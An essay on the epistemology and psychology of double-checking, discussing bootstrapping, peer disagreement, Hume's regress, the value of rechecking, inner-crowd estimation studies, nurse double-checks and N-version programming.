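James Van Cleve argued in "Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?" (2003) that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to skepticism. On his view, we may have to accept bootstrapping if we are to know anything.

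Cohen thinks this problem can be avoided. Before looking at a card, I can suppose that it looks red. Under that supposition, I can infer that it is red, using whatever rule entitles me to trust my eyes. This justifies me in believing that *if* the card looks red, it is red. So I have some reason to trust my color vision before I see any cards. When I look at them, I learn their colors but gain no further reason to trust my eyes.

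Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, objects that the experience of a card's looking red is what justifies me in believing that it is red, and I don't have that experience when I merely suppose that I do. He gives a parallel from Descartes, who held that even an atheist is certain of a theorem while he clearly and distinctly perceives that it is true, but loses that certainty when he only remembers having perceived it, because he hasn't proved that such perceptions can be trusted. If Cohen's method worked, the atheist could supply that proof by supposing that he clearly perceives something, inferring that it is true, and generalizing. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would rightly have rejected this.

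Whether or not Cohen's method works, he has a good reply to anyone who accepts bootstrapping. Someone who always saw red as green would also pass the card test. So even if we must trust our eyes without checking them first, passing the test gives us no further reason to trust them. Van Cleve's argument is also much weaker for instruments. A driver can refuse to believe an untested fuel gauge without being a skeptic, and she can still find out how much fuel she has.

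### What a re-run can reveal

If Ines adds up her receipts again to check her arithmetic, the two totals could differ, so she isn't conducting a no-lose investigation. But if she took ten matching totals as evidence that she had read the smudged receipt correctly, she would be making Roxanne's mistake.

Even Roxanne could usefully test the gauge by switching the ignition off and on again. If the needle pointed to "full" and a minute later to "¼", she would know that the gauge was erratic. Cohen makes a similar concession about the cards. If their colors had seemed unstable, I would have had a reason to doubt my eyes, so their steadiness is some evidence for my color vision, though not nearly enough to show that it is reliable.

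The same limit applies if Ines works many problems twice to find out how good she is at adding in general. As before, let *e* be her chance of slipping on an attempt, *m* the number of wrong totals a slip can lead to, and *s* the share of problems on which she makes a systematic error. The probability that her two answers to a problem match is

(1 − e)² + e²/m

and *s* doesn't appear in it. The following table compares three people, assuming that *m* is 10.

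| Slips (e) | Systematic errors (s) | Problems on which both answers match | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 81% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% | 97% |
| 1% | 30% | 98% | 69% |

The third person agrees with herself as often as the second and much more often than the first, but she is the least accurate of the three.

Disagreeing with oneself is more conclusive than agreeing. If Ines solves 100 problems twice and gets different answers on 19 of them, at least one answer to each of those 19 is wrong, so at least 19 of her 200 answers are wrong. If her two answers match on every problem, they could all be right or all be wrong.

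Consistency can still be indirect evidence of accuracy. If people who rarely slip also rarely misread receipts, Ines's matching totals give her some reason to think she reads carefully. But somebody must first have established that connection by comparing people's answers with the correct ones.

A reasoner with only one instrument can sometimes do better than repeating the same measurement. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everything will show 72 for a woman who weighs 70, however often she steps on it. But if she also weighs her 15-kilo suitcase, the scale shows 17, and if she steps on it holding the suitcase, it shows 87. Since 72 and 17 add up to 89, not 87, she has caught a systematic error using only the scale's own readings. The same test would miss a scale that reads everything 10% too heavy, because it would show 77, 16.5 and 93.5, and the first two add up to the third. Using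 a source to test itself is therefore legitimate when the test could have exposed the error in question.

### Two friends at the races

Roxanne concluded that her gauge was reliable by trusting its readings. In the horse-race argument mentioned earlier, *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) compares this with giving one's own opinions extra weight.

Two friends, Omar and Felix, watch a race between Horse A and Horse B. Beforehand, each thinks that if they disagree about who won, they are equally likely to be mistaken. Omar becomes confident that Horse A won, and Felix becomes equally confident that Horse B did. Nobody tells them the result. Elga thinks each should now consider himself no more likely to be right than the other.

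Suppose Omar could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right. He would then have some evidence that he had judged this race correctly and Felix hadn't, and so some evidence that he was the better judge. But he has learned only that they disagree, which is no reason to think better of himself than of Felix.

The absurdity is clearer over a long series. Suppose Omar and Felix disagree about a hundred races, still without learning any results, and Omar is 70% confident of being right each time. He will expect that he was right on 70 races and Felix on 30. If he treats the races as independent, he will be more than 99.99% sure that he was right more often, and he will conclude that he is the better judge. Felix, reasoning the same way, will be just as sure that he is better than Omar.

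Elga adds that it makes no difference whether Omar really has judged the races better, because comparing his verdicts with Felix's gives him no evidence that he has. Omar shouldn't favor Felix's verdicts either, since he could then convince himself, in the same way, that Felix was the better judge. The only figure that avoids both results is 50%.

This is an argument for the *equal weight view*, though Elga's version doesn't always recommend 50%. It says Omar should be as confident that he is right as he would have been, before judging the race, that he would be right if he and Felix disagreed in circumstances like these. If he knows that Felix can't think straight in hot weather, he might have been 80% confident that he would be right if they disagreed on a hot day, and he should keep that confidence when they do. But the circumstances can't include Omar's detailed reasons for thinking that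 Horse A won, a restriction much like Christensen's Independence.

### Objections to equal weight

In earlier work, Kelly suggested that when two peers disagree, the more reasonable one is typically whoever judged the evidence correctly. If Omar did, he could favor his verdict because it was correct, not because it was his. Elga finds the conclusion about the hundred races just as absurd in that case. He seems right about the races, since neither friend has anything like a written proof to show the other.

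Kelly (2010) also argued that it is the equal weight view that permits bootstrapping. Suppose the evidence makes some claim 30% likely, but two peers misjudge it badly, and one is 70% confident of the claim while the other is 90% confident. After comparing their estimates, both move to the average, 80%. If rationality requires only that they give each other equal weight, their 80% confidence is now perfectly reasonable, even though they have done nothing except average two mistakes.

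Tal, in *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping*, examines several replies. Brian Weatherson proposed limiting the view to people whose opinions were rational to begin with. Others treat moving toward a peer's opinion as necessary for a rational belief but not sufficient, which is also how Christensen answered Kelly's example of Right and Wrong. Tal objects that this does little to settle what it is rational to believe when a peer disagrees. The objection shows that the equal weight view is incomplete, but the horse races still show that Omar isn't entitled to favor himself just because he and Felix disagree.

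A more familiar complaint is that the equal weight view seems to require us to suspend judgment about nearly everything, since intelligent and well-informed friends disagree on almost any political or philosophical question. Elga replies that we count fewer of these friends as peers than we suppose. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of the questions they have already discussed, which include whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it.

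One might answer that Ann should treat all these questions as one large disagreement and set aside her views on all of them. Elga replies that Ann would then have set aside so much of her moral and political outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Without such a fact, the equal weight view would give no verdict, so it wouldn't require her to suspend judgment.

This reply lets Ann keep her convictions but gives her little reason to be confident in them. Her low opinion of Beth rests on a series of disagreements that only Ann has scored, and Omar came to think so highly of himself in the same way. But Omar began with a reason to think Felix was his equal, whereas Ann may have no neutral starting point. If she and Beth disagree only about abortion and a few related questions, she does have one, and Elga accepts that she should then give Beth's opinion significant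 weight.

Some critics object that a person with 99 peers would have to give her own careful thinking only a hundredth of the total weight. Elga doesn't find this troubling. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as she is independently get the same answer and she gets a different one, she should be extremely confident that they are right.

### When both answers are one's own

Elga applies the same view to disagreements with one's former self. For example, someone might reconsider a philosophical theory she accepted years ago and find that she would reject it now if she hadn't accepted it then. She should set aside both her old conclusion and her recent thinking, and ask which self she would expect to be right in such a disagreement. If she has become sharper, learned something relevant or found a clear mistake in her old reasoning, she can favor her present view. After a religious conversion,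 she will think her former self was wrong about many related questions and will give its opinion little weight.

If Ines adds the same figures twice, a few minutes apart, and gets 92.60 and then 82.60, and she can't find a mistake in either calculation, the second total is no more likely to be right just because it came later. If she always sided with her second answer, she would soon have a long list of apparent corrections. The list wouldn't show that she adds better the second time, because she would have judged every case herself without ever finding out the right total.

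## When should one check again, and when should one stop?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that even an expert mathematician does not fully trust a result as soon as he finds it. His confidence grows each time he runs over his proof, grows further when his friends approve it, and is greatest when the learned world applauds it. Hume noted that merchants are similarly cautious. In long accounts they seldom trust arithmetic alone, and they lay out the figures so that the total is more likely to be correct than the bookkeeper's skill would make it.

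Hume argued that anyone who reasoned consistently about his own fallibility would end up believing nothing. A more natural conclusion is that people should keep checking until it no longer helps much.

### Hume's regress

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, tests the argument on an example. I solve a quadratic equation and find that its only positive solution is 16. If I'm wrong I will lose $1,000, and someone offers to insure me against the loss. My records show that I get 95% of such equations right, so I should pay up to $50 for the insurance. Millican agrees with Hume so far. Even if the rules of algebra are infallible, I can make mistakes in applying them, and my past mistakes are a fair guide to how far I should trust my answer.

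Hume then points out that my estimate of 95% is also a fallible judgment. I have to allow for the chance that it's wrong, but that allowance is fallible too, so I have to make another allowance for it, and so on forever. Each new doubt reduces my original confidence, until there is a "total extinction of belief and evidence." I would end up with no opinion about whether 16 is right, rather than becoming sure that it's wrong.

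Hume didn't think this had ever happened to anyone. He thought that after the first step or two the reflections become strained and stop affecting what we believe, and that nature makes us go on believing things just as it makes us breathe. But he could find no error in the argument.

The error is inferring "I should be less confident" from "my estimate might be wrong." Suppose I distrust the 95% and think my true success rate is equally likely to be 92%, 95% or 98%. The average is still 95%, so I should still pay $50 for insurance. Doubting an estimate lowers it only if I have reason to think it was too high. Millican imagines that I recheck my records and get 97%. That second estimate is also fallible, but it makes me more confident of my answer and lowers what I should pay for insurance to $30.

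Hume may have been thinking of cases in which probabilities multiply. If ten horses each have a 95% chance of winning their races, a bet that needs all ten to win has only a 60% chance. Or suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each of them accidentally reverses it one time in twenty. After ten people the message is 67% likely to be right, and after fifty it's barely better than a coin toss. Hume's argument needs probability to decay like this. But my estimate of my own reliability is more like further evidence, which may support my answer or count against it. It isn't a step in getting from the equation to the answer.

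Hume's defenders reply that it would still be arbitrary to stop. Ted Morris calls it "sheer dogmatism" to assess one's answer and then refuse to assess the assessment, unless that assessment is infallible. Millican answers that I don't have to take another step when I have no information to base it on. Sometimes I do have such information. If I had estimated my success rate many times before, and learned each time that my estimate was three points too high, I should lower 95% to 92% and pay $80 for the insurance. I should still answer 16, which would be more than ten times as likely as any other solution. Hardly anyone has the records needed to take the step after that.

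A worried person should usually recheck the result they doubt instead of moving to a higher level. If I doubt the 95%, I can count my records again. If I doubt the 16, I can solve the equation again, preferably by another method. Hume left the regress out of his 1748 *Enquiry*, which is full of examples, and Millican conjectures that Hume noticed the flaw when he tried to find an example of the regress.

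Thomas Reid had already made part of this reply in *Reasoning*, one of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He examines a proof in Euclid several times, finds nothing wrong, and then asks how likely he is to have made a mistake. The proof is short, he has nothing to gain from it, and he has had plenty of practice. These reasons to trust his judgment should strengthen his belief in the proof, as a good report of a witness's character strengthens the testimony.

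If someone decides that their reasoning was unreliable, perhaps because they were angry or in a hurry, they should be less confident in their proof until they have gone over it again calmly. But their conclusion may still be right, just as a biased judge may still have given the right sentence, and only the facts of the case can settle whether the judge did.

Reid also denied that an endless series of doubts must add up to a large doubt. If the first doubt lowers my confidence by five percentage points, and each later doubt lowers it by a twentieth as much as the one before, together they lower it by less than 5.3 points. He thought one careful re-examination of the evidence should count for more than an infinite series of such estimates. That seems right, though if he had misunderstood what the theorem says, he could calmly reread the proof many times without finding out.

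### May one double-check what one already knows?

Reid saw nothing odd in re-examining a proof he already accepted, but some philosophers now do. In a 2017 paper that Woodard quotes, Jane Friedman proposed that people ought not to investigate a question while knowing its answer. It would be baffling to hear someone say that she knows who won an election but is curious about who won. Friedman explains this by arguing that wondering about a question, or investigating it, means suspending judgment on it, and that nobody should suspend judgment about something while believing it.

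In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) applies this idea to a man who turns off the stove after breakfast and then keeps checking it. He looks at the dial, leaves, comes back to look again, and then feels the burner. Next he phones a neighbor and asks her to check, and then a friend, in case the neighbor isn't trustworthy. On Friedman's account, in each round he stops believing that the stove is off, inquires, and comes to believe it again.

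She doesn't object to double-checking once. People double-check addresses, recipes and proofs, and she regards this as a way of maintaining their beliefs. The same evidence can justify believing something and still leave room for suspending judgment about it, but evidence can also become too strong to leave that room. If I've just been chatting with Joe at a party and have left the room to fetch snacks, I can't reasonably suspend judgment about whether he is there. A man who keeps collecting good new evidence about his stove will eventually reach the same point, after which he can reopen the question only by suspending judgment without justification.

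So Friedman thinks the theory of knowledge can tell people to stop inquiring even when they know that another check would improve their evidence. She thinks they may still accept evidence that comes to them anyway. If the building superintendent happens to phone and say that the stove is off, the man may believe it and become more confident. She can't say exactly where the stopping point lies, but suggests that it has to do with being fully aware that one knows.

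Woodard replies that people can still know something while they check it. Alysha has studied hard for a math exam, finishes early and goes over her answers. Brad, who studied less, knows many of the same answers but has no time left to check them. If checking suspended Alysha's knowledge, she would know less than Brad while she was being more careful than him. It also sounds fine to say that I know I bought the tickets and am double-checking to be sure, even though it sounds odd to say that I know I bought them but wonder whether I did.

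Woodard also describes what people can gain by checking something they already know. Deming knows that she locked her door, but goes back and tries it because she wants to be certain. Sam remembers packing a bottle of hot sauce on Monday and is 90% confident that he did. He looks in his backpack on Thursday so that he won't start doubting it before his trip on Saturday. Woodard calls this gain *resilience*, because it makes confidence less likely to collapse when new evidence turns up. Other checks, like the biologists' use of an electron microscope, guard against errors that the original method could have missed.

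A second check can be worth more than the gain in confidence suggests, because it also makes that confidence more resilient. With the error rates assumed earlier, Ines is 88% confident of 92.60 after adding her receipts once. If her second attempt gives a different total, her confidence in 92.60 falls to 47%. But if she gets 92.60 twice and a different total the third time, her confidence falls only from 98% to 97%.

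Friedman and Woodard both allow the first double-check and disagree mainly about the checker's state of mind during it. Alysha's case favors Woodard, though Friedman could answer that briefly suspending judgment does a careful student no harm. For someone deciding whether to check again, it matters more whether the check would bring any of the benefits Woodard lists. Ines would get almost none of them by adding the numbers a third time, because her confidence is already nearly as high as it can go. Friedman likewise says in a footnote that repeating the same test soon becomes pointless.

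### Is there a duty to double-check?

Alysha and the stove owner check because they want to, but a person who learns that she may have reasoned badly seems to have less choice. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira describes Andrea, who remembers the price of every course at dinner and works out in her head that she owes $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her mental arithmetic unreliable without her noticing. In fact the pill has had no effect and $45 is correct, but it still seems wrong for her to keep believing that she owes $45 as if nothing had happened.

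The usual explanation is that the news *defeats* her belief, meaning that it takes away her justification for holding it. On Christensen's version, she should set aside her calculation and ask how often someone in her condition gets such sums right. Palmira thinks the news first of all gives her a duty to check, and that the rest follows:

1. Andrea ought to double-check whether she owes $45.
2. If she ought to double-check this, she ought not to treat the question as settled.
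3. If she may keep her belief, she may treat the question as settled.
4. So she may not keep her belief.

The third line is the most disputable. Palmira supports it with the example of a man with no interest in soccer who hears from a reliable friend that Liverpool has beaten Real Madrid. He can believe this and never think about the match again. But a secret service with credible intelligence of a coming nuclear attack may also be justified in believing it, and surely ought to investigate further. Palmira answers that this is a practical duty created by the stakes, and that the third line concerns only what the evidence permits.

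Palmira claims that this view has an advantage when philosophers disagree about the defeat view itself. Its supporters seem to have to set aside their own reasons for it as soon as an equally good philosopher rejects it. Someone who has only a duty to double-check can keep using those reasons while the inquiry goes on.

Palmira also argues that a common version of the defeat view contradicts itself. According to this version, a belief is irrational if one has good reason to think it irrational. The news about the pill gives Andrea good reason to think her belief irrational, yet it is rational, since she calculated correctly. A defender of defeat can reply that her belief was rational only until she heard about the pill.

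A more basic objection is that Palmira has the explanation backward, and Andrea ought to check *because* she can no longer trust her answer. Palmira replies that looking for more evidence is a natural response to such news, whether or not the news defeats the belief. That may be so, but the defeat view better explains cases where checking is impossible. Palmira holds that Andrea has a duty to check even if she has no time to do so. She accepts that checking would be pointless if Andrea's source said every possible check would be unreliable too, but sets that case aside as a form of global skepticism. Andrea still shouldn't be confident in her answer of $45 in that case, and a duty to check doesn't explain why. Nor does it settle how confident she should be when the waiter is at the table and she has no time to check.

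### When a re-run is the only check available

Andrea could meet her duty by using a calculator or asking the manager. She could also check whether the pill has affected her, by taking a test for its effects or finding out whether her informant is usually right about such things. But she may only be able to work the sum out again in her head.

Palmira bases the duty on the fact that checking reliably leads to knowledge. If the pill has worked, a calculator will show Andrea that $45 is wrong, but a second mental sum may not. Suppose the pill makes half of her answers wrong and that, as before, a slip can lead to any of ten wrong answers. If only a tenth of her errors recur, getting $45 again should raise her confidence from 50% to 85%. If nine tenths recur, perhaps because the pill makes her forget the same rule each time, her confidence should rise only to 53%.

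By Palmira's own standard, then, a re-run fulfills the duty only if Andrea has some reason to think the pill causes slips. Otherwise, the sensible course is what Reid recommended to a man who had judged in anger: lower her confidence now and look at the matter again in better circumstances. If she has to pay before the pill wears off, she can hand over $45 and keep the bill.

The same limit affects Palmira's answer to another puzzle. Fifty trustworthy people tell Andrea about the pill, one after another, and she checks her answer after each warning. Palmira thinks Andrea will eventually be free to stop, because getting $45 every time is evidence that she is reliable about bills, which gradually cancels the warnings. That is reasonable if the results come from calculators and medical tests. If she did all fifty sums in her head, the matching answers would be no evidence against a mistake that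 the pill causes every time.

### The tenth look at the stove

Friedman's account of the man with the stove deliberately leaves out obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people can spend hours checking a switch or a dial. Vazard (2022), in *The Doxastic Profile of the Compulsive Rechecker*, asks what these people are looking for when they recheck. Dennis Whitcomb compared someone who checks an alarm clock five times in a row to a glutton who goes on eating after he has had enough. On Whitcomb's view, the checker has knowledge and wants more of it, whereas Friedman thinks that someone who rechecks a stove has stopped believing it is off and is trying to settle the question again.

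Vazard thinks Friedman's explanation leaves out the most puzzling feature of compulsive checking. Most people with the disorder know they have enough evidence to stop, but feel compelled to check anyway. The philosopher Taylor suggested that they know the stove is off but also wonder, "What if it's not?" Vazard objects that this makes their thoughts sound too much like idle speculation, because they take the threat very seriously and usually feel acute anxiety. She cites evidence that overactive error signals in the brain give them recurring feelings of uncertainty. In her view, these doubts are so serious that they no longer know the stove is off.

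If Vazard is right, the compulsive checker checks because she doubts that the stove is off, not because she is greedy for knowledge. People normally respond to doubt by checking, but her doubt came back without any new sign that the stove might be on. A tenth look at the dial won't get rid of the doubt, because the first nine gave her the same evidence and it returned each time.

The diagnosis would be different if she couldn't remember what she saw. Friedman mentions a theory that compulsive checkers see that the switch is off but can't properly recall it a short time later. In that case the tenth look replaces information she has lost, but she will soon lose it again, so she ends up no better off.

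### What another check is worth

Most people can decide when to stop by comparing what a check would gain with what it would cost. Woodard notes that David Blackwell and I. J. Good each proved that, if information costs nothing, a person deciding what to do can always expect to do at least as well by gathering more of it. But real checks take time, and they can raise false alarms. It is therefore worth checking again if

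(chance that the answer is wrong) × (chance that the check would then reveal and correct the error) × (cost of the error) > cost of the check

and time to stop when no available check meets this condition.

Suppose that in Millican's example, the 5% chance that my solution is wrong consists of a 4% chance that I made an algebra mistake and a 1% chance that I miscopied the equation from the page onto my worksheet. Any further check takes about $5 worth of my time. I could solve the equation on my worksheet again or substitute my answer into the equation on the page.

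| Next check | What it could reveal | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the worksheet equation a second time | A slip | About $40 |
| Solve it a third time, after two matching answers | The same slip made twice | About 17 cents |
| Put the answer into the equation on the page, after two matching answers | A copying error, or the same slip made twice | About $10 |
| Put the answer into the equation on the page straight away | A slip or a copying error | About $50 |

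Solving the equation a second time is well worth $5, but a third attempt would be worth less than $2 even if $10,000 were at stake. After two matching answers, I should still check against the page, because a copying error is the only error still at all likely. If the page says *x*² − 4*x* − 32 = 0 and I copied it as *x*² − 14*x* − 32 = 0, I will get 16 however often I solve it. Putting 16 into the equation on the page exposes the mistake, because it gives 160 instead of 0.

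The last row shows that I should have done this check first. It costs no more than solving the equation again and would have caught either kind of error, so I could have stopped there. A check that catches every error is worth $50, which is what I should have been willing to pay for full insurance.

The rule also explains why it can be sensible to check a fairly trivial matter. Woodard describes a man named LeBron who believes that the train on platform A goes to Manhattan. Taking the wrong train would be a minor inconvenience, but asking someone would be an even smaller one, so he asks. Some philosophers infer that he doesn't know where the train is going, since if he knew, he would have no reason to ask. Woodard replies that knowledge may permit him to board without asking, but doesn't require him to.

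In an earlier paper, Vazard suggests that feelings such as anxiety may normally help us inquire into the right matters, those where we could easily be wrong and where being wrong could do harm. These correspond to the chance of error and the harm it would do in the rule above. A fire would be terrible, so even a small chance that the stove is on can justify going back to look. But the rule also depends on whether the check would reveal the error. If the dial is broken, looking at it a tenth time won't show that the stove is on, but holding a hand near the burner might.

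I can use the rule with an average figure for my chance of error, as with the insurance, so my uncertainty about the exact figure doesn't restart Hume's regress. I also need a rough idea of how many of my mistakes would recur if I did the work again.

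## How often do people repeat their own mistakes?

Psychologists measure how much people's errors recur by asking them the same question twice and comparing both answers with the truth. Most of these experiments ask for estimates, such as the year of a historical event, because almost everyone gets them at least slightly wrong. An estimate can contain both chance error, which changes from one guess to the next, and systematic error, which recurs. Averaging a person's two guesses reduces only the chance error, so the gain from averaging shows how much of the error recurs.

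### Asking oneself twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight general knowledge questions. Every answer was a percentage, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States (then 30.3%). They then asked everyone, without warning, to make a second, different guess at each question. For 255 people this happened immediately after the first guesses, and for the other 173 it happened three weeks later.

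Whether people guessed again immediately or three weeks later, the average of their two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what they would have got by averaging their guess with a stranger's if they guessed again immediately, and about a third if they waited three weeks.

*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian students, following an analysis plan published before data collection. Averaging each student's two guesses again improved accuracy, whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later. The evidence that waiting increased the gain was mixed. The average beat first guesses by about the same margin in both groups, but it beat second guesses by more after the delay. In Vul and Pashler's data, the delay made a clear difference only in the comparison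 with first guesses.

It's simpler to use both guesses at once. Let *S* be the average squared error of a single guess, and *A* the average squared error when each person's two guesses are averaged. If the errors in the two guesses were unrelated, *A* would be half of *S*. If every error recurred exactly, *A* would equal *S*. The share of the squared error that recurs is therefore

2A/S − 1

and the published averages give these results:

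| Experiment | Time between guesses | S | A | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 597 | 508 | 70% |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 576 | 447 | 55% |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 602 | 541 | 80% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 553 | 467 | 69% |

By this measure, errors recurred less after a delay in both experiments. The Belgian comparison is weaker because Steegen and colleagues recruited the delayed group separately, and its members were about three years older on average.

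Even after three weeks, more than half of the squared error recurred, which suggests that people who estimate something twice mostly repeat their errors. This figure isn't quite the recurrence share *q*, which counts wrong answers regardless of how wrong they are. Ines also can't use it to work out how often she would repeat a mistake in addition.

### Guessing the pearls in a glass

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyzed a much larger set of guesses, all 1.2 million made in three contests run by the Dutch chain Holland Casino. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The most accurate guessers shared €100,000. Each year about 60,000 people guessed more than once.

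They divided the error in each guess into an error μ that everyone shares, a lasting bias that differs from person to person, and noise that changes from one guess to the next. Call the variance of the personal biases τ² and the variance of the noise σ². If people don't learn as they go, the expected squared error is

- μ² + τ² + σ²/t for the average of *t* guesses by one person
- μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T for the average of single guesses by *T* people

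Averaging one person's repeated guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging guesses from different people also reduces the personal biases. In the casino contests, τ² was about twice σ². If *t* grows without limit, the two expressions are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ², or about 1.5. So someone who averaged an unlimited number of their own guesses would do about as well as if they could average the guesses of 1.5 people, and worse than if they averaged one guess of their own with one from someone else.

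Real players also improved with practice, which raises the figure to between 1.6 and 2.1. Even so, averaging ten guesses from one player was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two players.

The formula used for the table above gives similar results. When the same player guessed again, between 69% and 75% of the squared error recurred, depending on the year. Two different players shared only about 2% to 11% of it. The 11% is for 2015, when the typical guess was 86% too high. Asking more visitors could not have corrected that shared error.

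Van Dolder and van den Assem also found that waiting helped. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 if they entered both at the same time, and about 0.5 if several weeks passed. Averaging the two reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% for guesses entered together and by about 30% for guesses made weeks apart. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, but the pattern was the same in all three years. The researchers estimate that even unlimited waiting between guesses would not make one person's guesses as good as two people's.

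### Assuming that the first answer is wrong

Waiting three weeks is often impractical. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get the same benefit at once by changing how people thought about the question. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then simply estimated the dates again, without seeing their earlier answers. The other half saw their earlier answers and followed these instructions:

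1. Assume that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of some reasons why, and of which assumptions could have been mistaken.
3. Decide whether these reasons make the estimate too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

Herzog and Hertwig called this *dialectical bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping in Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge. Averaging the two estimates reduced the typical error by 4.1% for students who followed the instructions, but by only 0.3% for those who just estimated again. Averaging with another student's estimate would have reduced it by 7.1%.

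To see why new assumptions might help, suppose a woman is asked when the first public steam railway opened. She remembers a train in a Victorian novel and guesses 1850. If she guesses again, she will probably think of the same novel and make much the same mistake. If she assumes that 1850 is wrong, she may remember that steam engines were already pumping out mines in the 18th century, and guess 1810. The correct answer is 1825. Her second guess is no better supported than her first, but it errs in the other direction because it relies on a different fact, so the average of the two, 1830, is closer than either.

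The second guess doesn't have to be accurate for averaging to help. If the first is ten years too late, averaging helps as long as the second is earlier than the first and less than thirty years too early. But if the new assumptions lead her to an even later date, averaging makes her answer worse.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated how much averaging helped on each question and then taken each student's median. Students who simply estimated again gave the same date both times on 20% of questions. Averaging couldn't change those answers, so many of these students had a median of exactly zero. Students who followed the instructions almost never repeated a date. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before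 and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) conceded in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. But they saw no reason to exclude the effect of repeated answers, since the purpose of the technique was to move people away from their first answer.

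That is a fair defense of their measure, but moving away from an answer helps only if it tends to cancel errors. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date 13.6% of the time with the instructions and 7.9% without them. Excluding questions on which students repeated their first estimate raises the 7.9% to about 10%. Some of the difference remains, so the instructions may have made errors less alike, but this experiment doesn't show that they made the averages more accurate.

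Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that people made more extreme second guesses when asked whether their first guess was too high or too low, a question that Herzog and Hertwig's instructions also include. This helped when the true answer was also extreme, but otherwise it tended to reduce the benefit of averaging the two guesses.

### Double-checks on the ward

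Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites a calculation that an independent double-check would reduce an error rate of 5% to 0.25%. The calculation multiplies 5% by 5%, so it assumes that the second nurse misses only 5% of the first nurse's errors.

Actual results have been much less impressive. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. If the second nurse accounts for the whole difference, the second nurse still missed 71% of the errors the first one missed.

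Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking works. They rated only three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 investigated whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

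The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, responded with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, which argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Part of the difficulty is that only three of the studies Koyama and colleagues reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent double-checks from primed ones. In an *independent* double-check, each nurse works out the details alone and they compare results only at the end. In a *primed* one, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose she calculated.

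Westbrook et al. (2021) made that distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. Reviewers who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these and an independent one on 1%, or 36 doses. Errors were not significantly less common with double-checks than without. The odds of an error were 11% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 21% higher. Checks took more than six minutes on average.

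When the policy let nurses choose, they double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses than on the ones they didn't double-check. Nurses may check more attentively when they have decided that a dose needs it. But they may also have chosen to check when errors were already less likely, so the checks may not explain the difference. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether such checks prevent errors.

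Interviews and observations on other children's wards suggest why independent checks are so rare. The wards studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* required two nurses' signatures, and a primed check was a quick way to get them. Some nurses also saw little point in repeating the whole procedure for a familiar patient on an unchanged dose. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." This is reasonable if Wednesday's check was sound, but if that check missed a mistake, the same mistake will get through every day.

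A second nurse may also defer to a senior colleague or assume the other nurse will catch any mistake. Patient Safety Solutions describes two people standing together while one reads out each item and the other nods. Both then sign for a dose that only one of them has worked out.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

People can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Software engineers have studied this in *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

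*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They shared a specification but worked separately. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

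Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

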